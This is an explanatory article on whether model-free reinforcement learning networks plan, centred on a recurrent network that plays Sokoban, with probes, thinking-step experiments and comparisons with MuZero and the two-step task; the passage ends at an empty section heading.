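# Emergent planning inside model-free reinforcement learning networks

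## Planning, world models and policies trained without one

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Model-based methods give the agent a way to predict what its actions will lead to, and the agent can use those predictions to plan. Model-free methods leave this out and adjust the agent's choices from reward alone. Work since 2019 has called into question the long-standing view that model-based agents plan and model-free agents only react. Some neural networks trained with model-free methods behave as if they plan. Researchers who looked inside one of them, an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, found what appear to be plans among its activations, the numbers a network computes between input and output.

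### Policies, values and models

A very small maze is enough to fix the vocabulary. An agent stands at a fork. The left corridor reaches an exit after 2 steps, and that exit pays 4. The right corridor reaches an exit after 3 steps, and that one pays 10. Every step costs 1. The return of a course of action is the sum of its rewards to the end of the episode, so going left returns 4 − 2 = 2 and going right returns 10 − 3 = 7. (Many systems also multiply later rewards by a discount factor a little below 1. The maze does without.)

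A policy maps each state the agent can be in to an action, or to a probability for each action. A value function gives the return the agent can expect from a state, or from taking action *a* in state *s* and following its policy afterwards. The second kind is usually written $Q(s,a)$. A transition model gives the state that follows from a state and an action, or the probabilities of the states that might follow. A value function also makes predictions, but only about reward. For example, a value of 7 for turning right at a fork gives the expected return from that turn but does not describe the corridor it leads to.

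An agent can learn that number without a model. The value of an action equals the immediate reward plus the value of whatever comes next, which is known as the Bellman equation. An agent exploring the maze first learns that the last step before the right-hand exit is worth −1 + 10 = 9. On later visits it learns that the step before that is worth −1 + 9 = 8, and then that turning right at the fork is worth 7. On the left, the values are 3 and then 2. From then on, the agent chooses at the fork by comparing the two stored values, 7 and 2. This is the simplest form of model-free learning. Modern systems replace the table of stored values with a neural network, which can generalize to states it has not encountered, but they still learn from reward.

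*Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), distinguishes planning from learning by the agent's access to its environment and by the solution it stores. A model gives the agent *reversible* access, which means it can try an action from a state, go back, and try another from the same state, in any order. In the real environment, an agent that has stepped into a corridor must carry on from there. Planning methods store a local solution, which covers the states around the present one and is often discarded after use. Learning methods store a global solution, which is a policy or value function for every state. Planning in the strict sense uses a model and a local solution, model-free reinforcement learning uses a global solution without a model, and model-based reinforcement learning uses both a model and a global solution.

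### MuZero as an explicit planner

DeepMind's MuZero is the standard example of an agent that plans with a learned model. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues built it from three functions that they trained together (*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, 2019). A representation function turns past observations into a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and a candidate action and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state. A prediction function takes a hidden state and returns a policy and a value. By applying the dynamics function repeatedly, MuZero can look ahead along a sequence of moves without playing them.

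Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) decides which lines to follow. The search grows a tree whose root is the present hidden state. For each action *a* from a state *s* the tree stores a visit count $N(s,a)$, a mean value $Q(s,a)$ and a prior probability $P(s,a)$, which comes from the policy. One simulation starts at the root and picks, at each state, the action with the highest

$$Q(s,a) + c \cdot P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

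where *c* starts at about 1.25 and grows very slowly with the number of visits. The first term favours actions that have done well so far. The second favours actions to which the policy gives a high probability and which the search has seldom tried, and it shrinks as the visits mount up. When the simulation reaches the edge of the tree, the dynamics function computes one new state and the prediction function estimates its value. The program then carries that value back along the path, adds the predicted rewards on the way, and updates the mean value of every action it passed through. MuZero ran 800 such simulations for each search in board games and 50 in Atari video games, and then chose its move according to how often the search had visited each one.

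At the fork, the early simulations would give the left corridor a value near 2 and the right corridor a value near 7. Later simulations would mostly go right, and the visit counts would decide the move. Anyone who inspected the tree at that moment would find both corridors in it, each with a value. The usual inference is that an agent with a world model has plans that an inspector can examine before it acts, and Moerland and colleagues list something close to this among the benefits of having a model. By the same reasoning, a model-free policy has no plans, so an inspector can only watch what it does.

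Two details of MuZero complicate this split. First, training does not require the hidden states to resemble the game. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that these states have "no semantics of environment state attached". The search tree therefore lists the moves under consideration, but each position in it is a vector that need not look like a board. Second, MuZero still played Atari games well with a single simulation, which amounts to choosing moves by the policy network without search. The paper suggests that the network had by then learned to "internalise the benefits of search". This could mean that the network learned to do some searching of its own in a single pass, or that it learned which moves search tends to recommend. The same ambiguity arises for networks that never had a search procedure attached.

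### The fork with a blocked corridor

At the open fork, an observer would see three different agents go right and take the same three steps, though each chooses that route differently. The lookup table compares 2 with 7. An explicit planner like MuZero simulates both corridors. A hidden planner has no separate world model but still traces both corridors in its activations.

Suppose a wall now blocks the right corridor just short of the exit, and none of the agents is trained further. The explicit planner, provided its model has learned what walls do, predicts only penalties on the right and a return of 2 on the left, so it turns left. The hidden planner also turns left, because its internal route to the right stops at the wall. The table's entries are indexed by position, and the agent's position hasn't changed. The stored value for going right is still 7, so the table-based agent goes right,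 incurs a penalty of 1 at every step and never gets out. It could learn to turn left only if training resumed and it walked into the wall often enough for the stored values to fall.

Blocking a corridor can reveal that an agent is using a lookup table, but it cannot distinguish planning from the learned responses of a policy trained on thousands of mazes with blocked corridors. Such a policy receives the wall as part of its input, and training has strengthened the connection from "wall on the right" to "turn left", so it turns left without representing any later step. Harder mazes with several exits and walls do not fully solve this problem, because some set of stored responses can pass any finite list of tests. However, the more varied the unfamiliar mazes are, the less likely it is that a network of a given size gets through them on stored responses. Behaviour can therefore provide evidence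 about whether the agent planned, sometimes strong evidence, but settling the question requires examining how the network arrived at its choice.

### Look-ahead, search and planning

A network *looks ahead* when it represents future moves and uses them to choose the present one. It can do this with a single sequence of moves. For example, a network looks ahead if it traces only the right-hand corridor and turns right because of what it traced. *Search* is look-ahead that compares several possible sequences. *Decision-time planning* means choosing the present action by forming possible future actions and evaluating their predicted consequences. "Decision-time" distinguishes it from using a model during training to improve a policy that later acts without one.

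A search can compare lines without evaluating their later consequences. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), a paper on agents built from language models, illustrates this with beam search, which extends several partial lines at once and keeps those with the best accumulated score. At the fork, a search that follows both corridors for two steps has a score of 4 − 2 = 2 on the left and −2 on the right. If it then keeps only the better line, it drops the right corridor one step before the exit, where the reward is 10. MuZero avoids this mistake because it adds an estimate of future reward. The square before the right-hand exit has a value of 9, so the right corridor gets the correct total of −2 + 9 = 7.

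The definition that most of the Sokoban work relies on comes from Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They take a plan to be a sequence of potential future actions, and they count an agent as planning if it meets three conditions:

1. It forms plans.
2. It evaluates them by predicting their consequences.
3. The plans influence it when it acts.

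Each condition excludes something that could be mistaken for planning at the fork. The policy trained on blocked corridors fails the first, since nothing in it represents a later step. If a network works out the route to the nearest exit and always follows it, it meets the first and third conditions but not the second, and it would walk left for a return of 2. A network that represents the whole right-hand route, however accurately, fails the third condition if that representation is a by-product and another part of the network picks the move.

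The definition deliberately omits any mention of a separate world model. Earlier definitions in reinforcement learning require a planning agent to interact with an explicit model, which rules out model-free agents before anyone has examined them. Bush and colleagues still require the agent to predict the consequences of its actions, but they leave open how it does so. They point out that neighbouring fields define planning in much the same way. Classical artificial intelligence treats it as the search for a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to a goal, and one neuroscientific definition describes it as choosing actions by the desirability of their outcomes. The network they studied, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), is alone in its category of their classification because it has neither an explicit model nor an explicit search procedure. MuZero learns its model but uses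 a search procedure that people designed. Another agent, Thinker, also learns how to search, but still over an explicit model.

A stricter definition of planning could start from the survey by Moerland and colleagues. If planning requires a model, and a model is reversible access to the environment's dynamics, then the network would have to support queries about any state and any action. Nobody has claimed that the DRC does. *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, Bush's plain-language account of the work, describes the network's recurrent state as an implicit model and "not a true world model", because the agent does not approximate the full dynamics. It also argues that the state is close enough to a model, since it lets the agent put together future actions and predict their effects. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but it may also affect what an inspector can learn from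 the network. MuZero's dynamics function accepts any action from any hidden state, including bad moves the agent would never make. A network that represents only the routes it might take may contain no information about the others.

The second condition is open to a different objection, because the evidence that the Sokoban agent evaluates its plans is largely qualitative. Bush and colleagues show episodes in which the route they read out of the network changes from one that cannot work to one that can. A conflict between two local rules could produce the same change without the network evaluating the first route. The word "sequence" in the definition is also a problem. The same researchers tested whether the network encodes the agent's action at each of the next ten steps, and found no good sign that it does, at least not in a form that a linear readout can recover. They found something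 closer to a map, with a direction marked on each square that matters. The map fixes the order of moves along each route but not which route comes first. That seems to be a weakness in the wording of the definition more than in the claim that the agent plans.

Others accept the findings but question how widely they apply. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes the Sokoban work and related work on a chess network as "task-specific and horizon-bound". "Horizon-bound" fits the chess study, which looked for moves a fixed distance ahead, but it fits the Sokoban work poorly, because the researchers there asked in which direction a box would next leave a given square, however late in the episode that happened. "Task-specific" is fair, since Bush and colleagues themselves leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

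### Why Sokoban

Sokoban puts an agent in a walled grid with some boxes and an equal number of target squares. In the version that Bush and colleagues used, the grid is eight squares by eight, with four boxes and four targets. At each step the agent moves up, down, left or right, or stays where it is. If it moves onto a square with a box, it pushes the box one square in the same direction. If a wall or another box blocks the way, neither the agent nor the box moves. The agent cannot pull boxes. An episode ends when every box is on a target, or at a time limit of between 115 and 120 steps. The agent receives a penalty of 0.01 for each step, a reward of 1 for pushing a box onto a target, a penalty of 1 for pushing one off, and a further reward of 10 for completing the level. The game has no randomness and the agent can see the whole grid, so with enough foresight it could work out the entire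 solution before its first move.

Sokoban requires foresight because boxes can be pushed but not pulled. A box pushed into a corner stays there, and if that leaves a target without a box, the level can no longer be solved. In an ordinary maze, an agent that takes the wrong corridor can turn round and eventually get out by trial and error. Bush and colleagues designed Sokoban levels in which a box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, with another box and its target at the far end. An agent that considers only the next reward will push the first box straight onto its target, which earns 1 immediately but seals the corridor. It can then get at most three boxes onto targets, and the step penalties that build up until the time limit bring its total below 2. If it had pushed the first box aside, it could have solved the level and earned 14, minus small step penalties.

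Memorising solutions is not realistic either, because four boxes, four targets and an agent can be arranged on an empty eight-by-eight board in more than 20 trillion ways, even before adding walls. Sokoban with boards of any size is also PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the puzzle. *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space* (2026) concludes that learned policies guaranteed to finish every run within a polynomial number of steps cannot solve every Sokoban puzzle unless the problem classes NP and PSPACE are the same. Most theorists believe they are different.

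Results like these concern boards that grow without limit, so they imply little about an eight-by-eight grid, and a network can score well without solving every level. They also do not rule out good rules of thumb. Training could instil the rule "do not plug a corridor that has a box at the far end", just as it could instil the rule about walls at the fork. Sokoban is a good place to look for planning because shallow rules can lead to serious mistakes that planning could avoid, but success at the game does not prove that a network plans.

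### Probes, patching and ablation

Researchers have several standard tools for studying a network's internals, and each supports a different kind of conclusion. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a chosen property from the network's activations. A linear probe has one weight vector for each possible answer, takes the dot product of each vector with the activations, and picks the answer with the highest result. To study the agent's choice at the fork, one could record the network's activations at the start of many mazes and train a linear probe to predict which corridor the agent will take. If the probe succeeds on mazes it has not seen, the activations contain that information in a form a linear probe can read. An identical probe trained on the raw picture of the maze serves as a control. If it does equally well, the first probe's success is not evidence that the network has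 worked anything out. Even if the first probe does better, the network may not use the information the probe reads.

*Activation patching* tests whether the network uses a given activation. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, say the open maze and the blocked one, and copies a single activation from the blocked run into the open run. If the agent now turns left even though the right corridor is open, that activation has a causal effect on the choice, at least for this pair of mazes. A related method adds a probe's weight vector to the activations to push the network towards representing a particular answer. Bush and colleagues used it to test whether the plans they had decoded steer the agent. *Ablation* removes a component, usually by setting it to zero, and measures what gets worse. It can show that the network depends on the component, but not what the component contributes.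 It can also hide a real dependence if other parts make up for the loss, or overstate one if zero is a value the network never produces there in normal running.

Probes mainly test the first of the three conditions, that the agent forms plans, and interventions such as patching test the third, that the plans influence the agent. Neither tool directly measures the second condition, evaluation. To show that a network abandoned a route *because* it predicted a bad outcome, a researcher has to find the part of the network that represents that prediction and then show that the route changes when that part changes.

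## Behaviour that looks like planning in agents trained without a model

The first evidence for hidden planning came from behaviour, about five years before researchers used probes and interventions on a Sokoban agent. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) used only model-free reinforcement learning to train a general-purpose recurrent network, which carries memory from each step to the next, on Sokoban and several other puzzles. They reported that the network had many of the characteristics of a planner.

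Guez and colleagues judged planning by its effects. They asked whether a definition that requires a model should exclude a network that learned to imitate a planning procedure almost perfectly. They proposed instead that a planner should cope with unfamiliar layouts, learn from fairly little data, and do better when it has more time to compute. Under the definition that Bush and colleagues later adopted, these effects are not enough to show planning, because something else might also produce them.

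### The Deep Repeated ConvLSTM

The network was the first DRC, the design that Bush and colleagues later studied. Its memory has the same layout as the board, with a set of numbers for every square. This layout comes from the ConvLSTM, a module that combines a convolution with a long short-term memory (LSTM). The convolution computes a new value for each square from that square and its neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the board. The LSTM keeps a memory and uses learned gates to control how much of it to retain and how much to overwrite.

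The network first passes its input through an encoder. In Sokoban, the input is an 80-by-80-pixel image, which two convolutional layers reduce to a 10-by-10 grid (the playable area plus its border of walls) with 32 numbers, or channels, for each square.

Above the encoder sits a stack of ConvLSTM layers, three of them in the version known as DRC(3,3). Each layer *d* holds a cell state *c*, which is its memory, and a hidden state *h*, which is its output. At tick *n* the layer updates both:

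$$c_d^{\,n} = f \odot c_d^{\,n-1} + i \odot g, \qquad h_d^{\,n} = o \odot \tanh(c_d^{\,n})$$

Here *f*, *i* and *o* are gates with values between 0 and 1, *g* is the proposed new content, and ⊙ is elementwise multiplication. If *f* is near 1 and *i* is near 0 at some square, the memory there barely changes. The layer computes the gates and *g* by convolving the encoded image, its own hidden state from the previous tick, and the hidden state of the layer below.

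The first layer has no layer below it, so it receives the top layer's hidden state from the previous tick, $h_0^{\,n} = h_3^{\,n-1}$. Each tick can therefore use the results of the one before. The whole stack runs three times on the same image before the agent acts, and the state after the third tick carries over to the next time step. A final stage computes a probability for each action and an estimate of the return from the top layer's hidden state and the encoded image.

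Each convolution covers a three-by-three area of squares, so it can move information by one square. Three layers and three ticks allow nine moves per action, which is about the width of the board. A shortcut called pool-and-inject also takes the mean and maximum of each channel over the whole board and gives every square a summary of them on the next tick. When Guez and colleagues removed this shortcut, the network learned more slowly at first but reached the same score. Without the link from the top layer to the bottom layer, scores varied more between training runs and ended slightly lower.

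The DRC has no built-in tree search or simulation of future states, and Guez and colleagues describe it as having no special structure for planning. However, its memory is laid out like the board and goes through many rounds of local updates, which suits any procedure that traces routes over a grid. A comparison network with ordinary LSTMs, whose memory is a flat list of numbers, solved 74% of Sokoban test levels, compared with 99% for the DRC.

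### New layouts, little data and extra time

Guez and colleagues tested generalisation by training DRC(3,3) on 900,000 randomly generated Sokoban levels and testing it on others. After a billion training steps, it failed on 1% of the test levels. When they tested with seven boxes instead of the four used in training, DRC(3,3) lost 3.5% of its performance, while DRC(1,1), a version with one layer and one tick, lost 18.5%. Bush and colleagues later suggested that a procedure that looks for routes between boxes and targets can handle additional pairs unchanged. This explanation is plausible, but a good rule for pushing a single box towards a free target would also work with more boxes.

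For the second mark, Guez and colleagues limited training to 900,000, 10,000 or 1,000 different levels, and let the network repeat the smaller sets many times. A network that memorises solutions will do much better on those levels than on new ones. With 10,000 levels, the gap between the share of training levels solved and the share of test levels solved was 6.5% for the larger network, DRC(3,3), and 33.5% for DRC(1,1). So the larger network memorised less, although one might expect it to memorise more. However, they saw a similar advantage when they trained both networks to copy an expert's moves, with no reinforcement learning. The advantage may therefore come more from the network's architecture than from learning from reward, and it is weak evidence on whether the network considers future actions.

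The third test is the one later researchers took up. Guez and colleagues forced trained networks to do nothing for up to ten steps at the start of each level. During these thinking steps, the board stayed the same while the network kept computing. On medium-difficulty levels, the DRC networks solved about 5% more. An ordinary LSTM network did not improve.

Guez and colleagues built the medium set by running a DRC(1,1) with its memory erased at every step and keeping only the levels that it failed to solve in ten attempts. One short burst of computation is therefore usually not enough for these levels, so extra computation has the best chance of helping on them.

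### Networks with planning built in

Three of the networks compared with the DRC had a built-in planning procedure. The layers of a value iteration network (VIN) imitate repeated Bellman updates, which spread values across a map. ATreeC unfolds a small tree of possible futures inside the network. Imagination-Augmented Agents (I2A) use a learned model of the environment to simulate what might happen next. Guez and colleagues trained all of them on the same Sokoban levels, along with networks that have no built-in planning procedure.

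| Network | Structure | Test levels solved after 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | Recurrent, memory laid out like the board | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | Deep convolutional network, no memory | 14% | 96% |
| CNN | Plain convolutional network, no memory | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | Learned model and simulated futures | 21% | 84% |
| LSTM(3,3) | Recurrent, flat memory | 5% | 74% |
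| ATreeC | Tree of futures inside the network | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | Layers that mimic value iteration | 12% | 56% |

The I2A figure is lower than the 90% its designers had reported, which Guez and colleagues attribute to differences in training. VIN was designed for mazes, where only the player moves. After a million steps of training on a maze task, it solved 80% of mazes, while the DRC solved 30%. After ten million steps, the DRC was slightly ahead, with 99% to VIN's 97%. A built-in planning procedure seems to save training time when it fits the task and hinder learning when it fits badly.

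These results show that an agent can reach a high score in Sokoban without built-in planning machinery. They are weaker evidence that the DRC plans. The ResNet starts afresh from the image at every step and still solved 96% of the levels, so most ordinary levels do not require an agent to build up a solution over time. The ResNet might plan within a single pass, but its score doesn't show whether it does. A high score doesn't require repeating the same layers either. On medium levels, a DRC with nine different layers and one tick ended at 94%, ahead of DRC(3,3) at 91.5%.

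Explicit search still solved more of the hardest levels. A tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94% of them in ten hours, while the nine-layer DRC solved 80% in less than 48 minutes.

### When thinking steps help

DeepMind did not release its trained networks, so Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) at the research organisation FAR AI trained their own for *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. They followed the original recipe closely and trained a DRC(3,3) for two billion steps. Their network has 1,285,125 parameters. The original paper listed about two million, but the DeepMind team confirmed privately that the two networks are of comparable size and that some of the published counts were typographical errors. The new network solved 99.3% of ordinary test levels and 76.6% of medium ones. A ResNet with more than twice as many parameters solved 97.9% and 59.4%.

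Six thinking steps, or 18 extra ticks, let the DRC solve "an extra 4.7% of levels". This appears to mean percentage points, since the researchers measure the effect by subtracting one solve rate from another. The rate on medium levels would then rise from about 77% to about 81%. With more steps, up to 16, the gain shrank slightly. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) gives the same 4.7% for ten repetitions of the first observation, but the replication reports it for six. Ten was the maximum in the original DeepMind test.

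The gain appears early in training. *Planning Behavior in a Recurrent Neural Network That Plays Sokoban* (Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave, 2024), the first version of the replication, reported that it emerges quickly and then slowly fades, but only on easier levels. The later version puts most of the rise in the first 70 million steps, less than 4% of the training run. After that, the benefit of thinking steps kept growing on hard levels and declined on medium ones. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the network learned better rules of thumb for the medium levels. The solve rates are also consistent with the network having learned to finish the same computation in fewer ticks, in which case extra ticks would add nothing even though it was planning as much as before.

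The levels that benefit from thinking steps tend to have longer optimal solutions, and in many of them greedy moves lead to failure. Taufeeque and colleagues examined levels that the agent solved with six thinking steps but not with none. Without thinking steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early on average. In one such level, it blocked the second box's route while moving the first. With thinking steps, it placed the first box so that it left room for the second. The forced pause helps partly by preventing a disastrous push in the opening moves. That can't be the whole explanation, because even without a pause the first box reached its target after more than six steps on average. In many levels, the pause was therefore over before the greedy push would have happened.

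A gain from thinking steps rules out a lookup table, because the weights and the image stay the same and a table would return the same action however long the agent waited. But it doesn't establish that the network compares routes. A reader commenting on *Pacing Outside the Box*, the FAR AI team's LessWrong post about the work, asked whether the network might use the time to extract more complex features from the board, as a deeper network without memory would. Suppose the network had learned to mark a square as a dead end if every way out of it leads to a dead end. Each application would spread the marks further along a corridor. With more ticks, the marks would cover longer corridors and the agent would lose fewer boxes in them, even though the network had represented no sequence of actions.

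Taufeeque and colleagues also compared the DRC with A*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising partial solutions first. If the network searched in a similar way, it should need more thinking steps on levels where A* examines more positions. They found no such correlation. This counts against a resemblance to A* but leaves open other kinds of search.

A later study tested generalisation much further than the original had. The network's last stage accepts only 10 by 10 boards, so the researchers replaced it with a simpler readout that works at any size. The altered network solved 59 of 480 levels that were larger than this in both dimensions, including one that took 128 thinking steps. It is hard to explain by memorisation how a network trained on small boards with four boxes could solve any of these. The network also failed in odd ways. On a family of zigzag levels, it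 succeeded on boards up to 15 by 15 and failed on everything larger, although the larger boards only add more lanes of the same kind. In another level, it tried indefinitely to push two boxes onto the same target. A general search procedure with correct rules and enough time should manage both, so if the DRC searches, its search is limited and sometimes faulty.

### Pacing

The DRC sometimes walks in a circle and returns to the same square without touching a box, leaving the level unchanged. The FAR AI team calls this pacing. On medium levels they recorded 13,702 such cycles, after merging overlapping ones, and most began in the first five steps of a level.

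Pacing can raise the agent's expected return, even though the replication penalises each step by 0.1, ten times as much as the original study. Solving a level in 30 steps, the median length of a solution in the training set, returns 14 − 3 = 11. If the agent places three boxes and gets the fourth one stuck, it accumulates penalties until the limit of 120 steps and ends with 3 − 12 = −9. The difference is 20, and a four-step cycle loses 0.4. Before discounting, the cycle is therefore worthwhile if the extra computation raises the chance of solving the level by more than two percentage points. Training also multiplied rewards by 0.97 for each step of delay, and a rough calculation that includes this discount puts the threshold nearer ten percentage points. Pacing is still worthwhile on a level that one hasty push would ruin, but not on an easy level, where the same penalties favour placing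 boxes greedily.

If the agent gains computation by pacing, then thinking steps should make pacing unnecessary. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this and found that six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the cycles that would have begun in the first five steps. They also made the agent stand still for *N* steps when it was about to begin an *N*-step cycle. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then spent at least 30 steps following the same path it had taken after the cycle. In 82.4% of cases, it did not begin another cycle within the next *N* steps.

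This is good evidence that the agent benefits from the computation during a cycle rather than from the walking. It is less clear that the agent learned to pace in order to gain time. It may simply wander until its network settles on a route, and standing still would work equally well in that case too. This seems to have happened in one of the team's test levels, which had two equally good routes. The agent took three steps along the right-hand route, then turned back and went left, though no useful computation seems to have required the detour.

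Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the DRC's pacing is not just a flaw that training failed to remove, because a ResNet trained the same way almost never paces. But the ResNet has no memory, so if it returns to the same position it computes the same action probabilities again and may cycle forever. Training therefore puts much more pressure on the ResNet to avoid cycles than on the DRC, and the comparison supports their reading only weakly. Better support comes from probes of the DRC, which showed that its predictions of where the boxes would go improved faster during cycles than during other moves at the same stage of a level.

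### The two-step task

Neuroscientists had the same problem with a much smaller task, which they use to test whether people and animals plan. In the two-step task, a subject first chooses between two actions, A and B. Action A usually leads to state *a* and action B to state *b*, but on a random 30% of trials a rare transition occurs and the chosen action leads to the other state. The subject then makes a second choice in that state and either gets a reward or doesn't. The chances of reward drift slowly, so the subject has to keep learning.

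The rare transitions are meant to distinguish planners from model-free learners. Suppose a subject picks A, lands in *b* by a rare transition and gets a reward. A simple model-free learner credits the action it took and becomes more likely to pick A again. A model-based learner credits state *b*, and since B is the usual way to get there, it becomes more likely to switch to B. Over many trials, the model-free learner tends to repeat rewarded choices whatever the transition was, while the model-based learner tends to repeat them after common transitions and switch after rare ones.

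Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues trained a recurrent network on this task with model-free reinforcement learning, and its choices showed the model-based pattern (*Prefrontal Cortex as a Meta-Reinforcement Learning System*, 2018). A recurrent network can adapt between trials without changing its weights because its hidden state retains a trace of recent choices and rewards. Guez and colleagues cite the 2018 result as earlier support for the idea that general recurrent networks can learn model-based behaviour.

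However, three years earlier, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, had shown by simulation that the pattern does not require planning. They used a simplified task in which common transitions happen 80% of the time, each second state offers a single action, and the chances of reward in the two states switch between 80/20 and 20/80 in blocks. Even the simple model-free learner seemed to take account of the transition in this task. Its stored values at the start of a trial are correlated with what happens next, and the usual analysis does not distinguish that correlation from planning. A correction to the analysis removes this error.

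Two other strategies pass even the corrected analysis. One treats the outcome of the last trial as a cue and learns by trial and error which action does well after each cue. There are only four cues, and the resulting habits fit in a short table:

| Last trial | Next choice |
|---|---|
| Reward in *a* | A |
| No reward in *a* | B |
| Reward in *b* | B |
| No reward in *b* | A |

An agent that picked A, landed in *b* and got a reward will now pick B, as a planner would, but without computing the consequences of either action. With the other strategy, the agent keeps a running estimate of which state is better and has a fixed response to each estimate. Both strategies get more reward than the simple model-free learner, so training favours them. Akam and colleagues warn that heavily trained animals are especially likely to acquire such habits because they have had many chances to learn the regularities.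 The same concern applies to a neural network trained on a very large number of trials.

Planning brings no advantage in the original task. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, the best model-based agent got a reward on 55.7% of trials and the best simple model-free agent on 55.8%, against 50% for random choice. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* reaches the same conclusion from separate simulations. In the simplified version of the task, the figures were 64.9% and 59.4%, so planning has an advantage there, but the same change also makes it worthwhile to learn model-free strategies that imitate planning.

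Experimenters can make planning harder to imitate. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version of the task in which the transitions occasionally reverse, so that A starts to lead mostly to *b*. The table above then gives the wrong answer about half the time. A subject who plans needs only to update their model of the transitions. But a recurrent network trained through thousands of reversals could learn to track both which transitions currently hold and which state is better, with a fixed response to each of the four combinations. Such a network would hold a small piece of a transition model in its memory and choose correctly after every reversal, without evaluating any possible future action.

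Sokoban has far too many layouts for a table of this kind, so the DRC's results are better evidence of planning than a network's choices in the two-step task. The main alternative explanation in Sokoban is that the network repeatedly applies a set of local rules, which could produce both the generalisation and the gain from thinking steps. Taufeeque and colleagues consider search the likelier explanation of the behaviour they recorded, but they write that they cannot rule out "multi-step heuristics".

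## Reading and changing the plans of a Sokoban agent

If the DRC plans, it must internally represent pushes that are still 20 steps away, which it would not need to do if it chose its moves by local rules of thumb. Bush and colleagues looked for these representations in a DRC(3,3) that they had trained for 250 million steps, about an eighth as long as FAR AI trained its network. Their agent solved 97.3% of unseen levels. They used probes to read the agent's future moves from its activations and tracked how the decoded moves changed while the network computed. Then they edited the activations to make the agent take a different route.

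### Two labels for every square

The DRC's memory has the same layout as the board, and in Sokoban the next state of a square depends only on the squares around it. The researchers therefore guessed that a plan would consist of information about individual squares rather than a list of moves. They defined two properties of a square, which they call concepts:

- *Agent approach direction* is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square.
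- *Box push direction* is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

Each concept has five classes: up, down, left, right and never. "Never" means that the event will not happen again before the episode ends.

Suppose a box stands three squares to the left of its target in an open row, with the agent just to the left of the box. If the agent pushes the box straight onto the target, the box push direction is "right" for the box's square and the two squares after it. It is "never" for the target, because the box stays there. The agent approach direction is "left" for the same three squares, because the agent enters each from the left. After the first push, the box push direction for the box's old square changes to "never", unless another box will pass through it later.

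These labels are based on what the agent does, which may differ from what it should do. Bush and colleagues ran each episode to its end and then labelled every square at every earlier step. If the agent got a box stuck in a corner on step 25, the labels for steps 1 to 24 include that push.

The probes read one layer's cell state after the last of the three ticks. The cell state at each square is a vector *g* of 32 numbers. A linear probe scores each of five classes *k* as $w_k \cdot g$, where $w_k$ is the weight vector for that class. The probe has 32 × 5 = 160 weights, which are the same at every square. Its only input is the cell state at that square, so it can use information about a wall five squares away only if the network has already brought that information to the square. A larger version reads a three-by-three patch and has 9 × 32 × 5 = 1,440 weights.

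The researchers trained the probes on 106,600 steps from 3,000 episodes and tested them on 25,700 steps from 1,000 episodes on other levels. Each board has 64 squares, so the training set has about 6.8 million labelled squares, far too many for 160 weights to memorise. As a baseline, the researchers trained probes of the same kind on the agent's observation alone, which uses seven numbers per square to indicate whether it is a wall, an empty floor, a box, the agent, a target, a box on a target or the agent on a target.

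### What the probes can read

Accuracy would be a misleading measure here because most squares have the same correct answer. The baseline's results imply that "never" is correct for about 80% of squares for the agent and 90% for boxes, so a probe that always answered "never" would have high accuracy without telling any squares apart. Bush and colleagues therefore used the macro F1 score. For a class such as "left", precision *P* is the share of the probe's "left" answers that are correct, and recall *R* is the share of true "left" squares that it finds. The F1 score for the class is $2PR/(P+R)$, and the macro F1 is the unweighted average over the five classes. A probe that always answers "never" scores zero on the four directions, so its macro F1 for the agent's moves is only about 0.18.

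The macro scores below are averages of the class scores that the researchers report.

| What the probe reads | Agent approach, one square | Agent approach, 3×3 patch | Box push, one square | Box push, 3×3 patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Observation only | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

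All three layers represent both concepts. Adding the neighbouring squares to the input roughly doubles the baseline's score but only slightly improves the score of the probes trained on the network's activations. Patches of five by five or seven by seven squares also add little. The network therefore seems to store what will happen at a square in that square's own activations.

The one-square baseline is easy to beat, however. Its only input is which of seven kinds a square belongs to, so it must give the same prediction for every square of a kind, and it never predicted "up", "down" or "left". The patch baseline is fairer, and the network's probes beat it comfortably, but it is still a linear readout of a small area. A small network trained to predict the same labels from the whole board would be a harder test, because it would show how much of the agent's future can be predicted from the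 position alone. Bush and colleagues report no such comparison.

The researchers also tested other concepts. When the probes had to predict only whether the agent or a box would use a square again, and not the direction, scores rose only slightly, so the network represents the direction as well as the visit. When the concepts were reversed, so that the probes had to predict the direction in which the agent would leave a square or a box would arrive on it, one-square probes did somewhat worse. This fits the rules of the game, because the agent pushes a box off a square by stepping onto that square, so the original two concepts describe the same event for the agent and the box.

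### Routes that grow, break and change

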